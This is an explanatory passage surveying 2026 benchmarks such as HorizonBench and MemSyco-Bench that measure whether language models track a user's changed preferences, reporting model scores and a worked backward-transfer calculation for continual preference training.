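Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether a model follows a person's current preference when an older one is also on record. *HorizonBench* has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation history. Some preferences change after a life event, and the user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference. For example, someone who liked philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. The model chooses among five answers, one of which fits the outdated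 preference.

The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. When models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Failure to update is therefore consistent across models but accounts for a small part of their errors. Scores were also low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

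A further test with newer models shows more clearly where updating fails. The models had the evidence of a change but did not infer the new preference from it. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% with the full history and 27.0% with only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised its score by 22 points. Gemini 4 Argon scored higher but showed the same pattern, with a gain of 11 points. Some caution is reasonable, because not every new chief executive wants direct advice. But when human annotators read about the event in 60 of these cases, the majority chose the intended new preference in 87% of them.

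Other benchmarks cover different kinds of change. *EvoArena* (2026) includes preferences that change up to five times as a user's experiences or routines change, and avoids arbitrary reversals. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent selects the valid preference after an update, and whether it applies a preference only to the person or situation it belongs to. The second test matters when groups disagree. According to *When Context Changes* (2026), ICF-Bench covers cases where later instructions and preferences replace earlier ones.

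These benchmarks test how models use conversations and stored memories, whereas COPR changes a model's weights. Son and colleagues trained on conflicting preferences, but all at once. Researchers could adapt their data by training on the labels from before the switch, then on those from after it, and scoring the pairs whose labels changed separately from those whose labels stayed the same.

Suppose that 80 of 100 old test pairs still have valid labels and that preferences have reversed on the other 20. If the model's agreement with the old labels falls from 90% to 85% on the valid pairs and from 90% to 20% on the reversed ones, backward transfer is −0.18. Forgetting accounts for 0.04 of that loss, and learning the new preferences accounts for the other 0.14.
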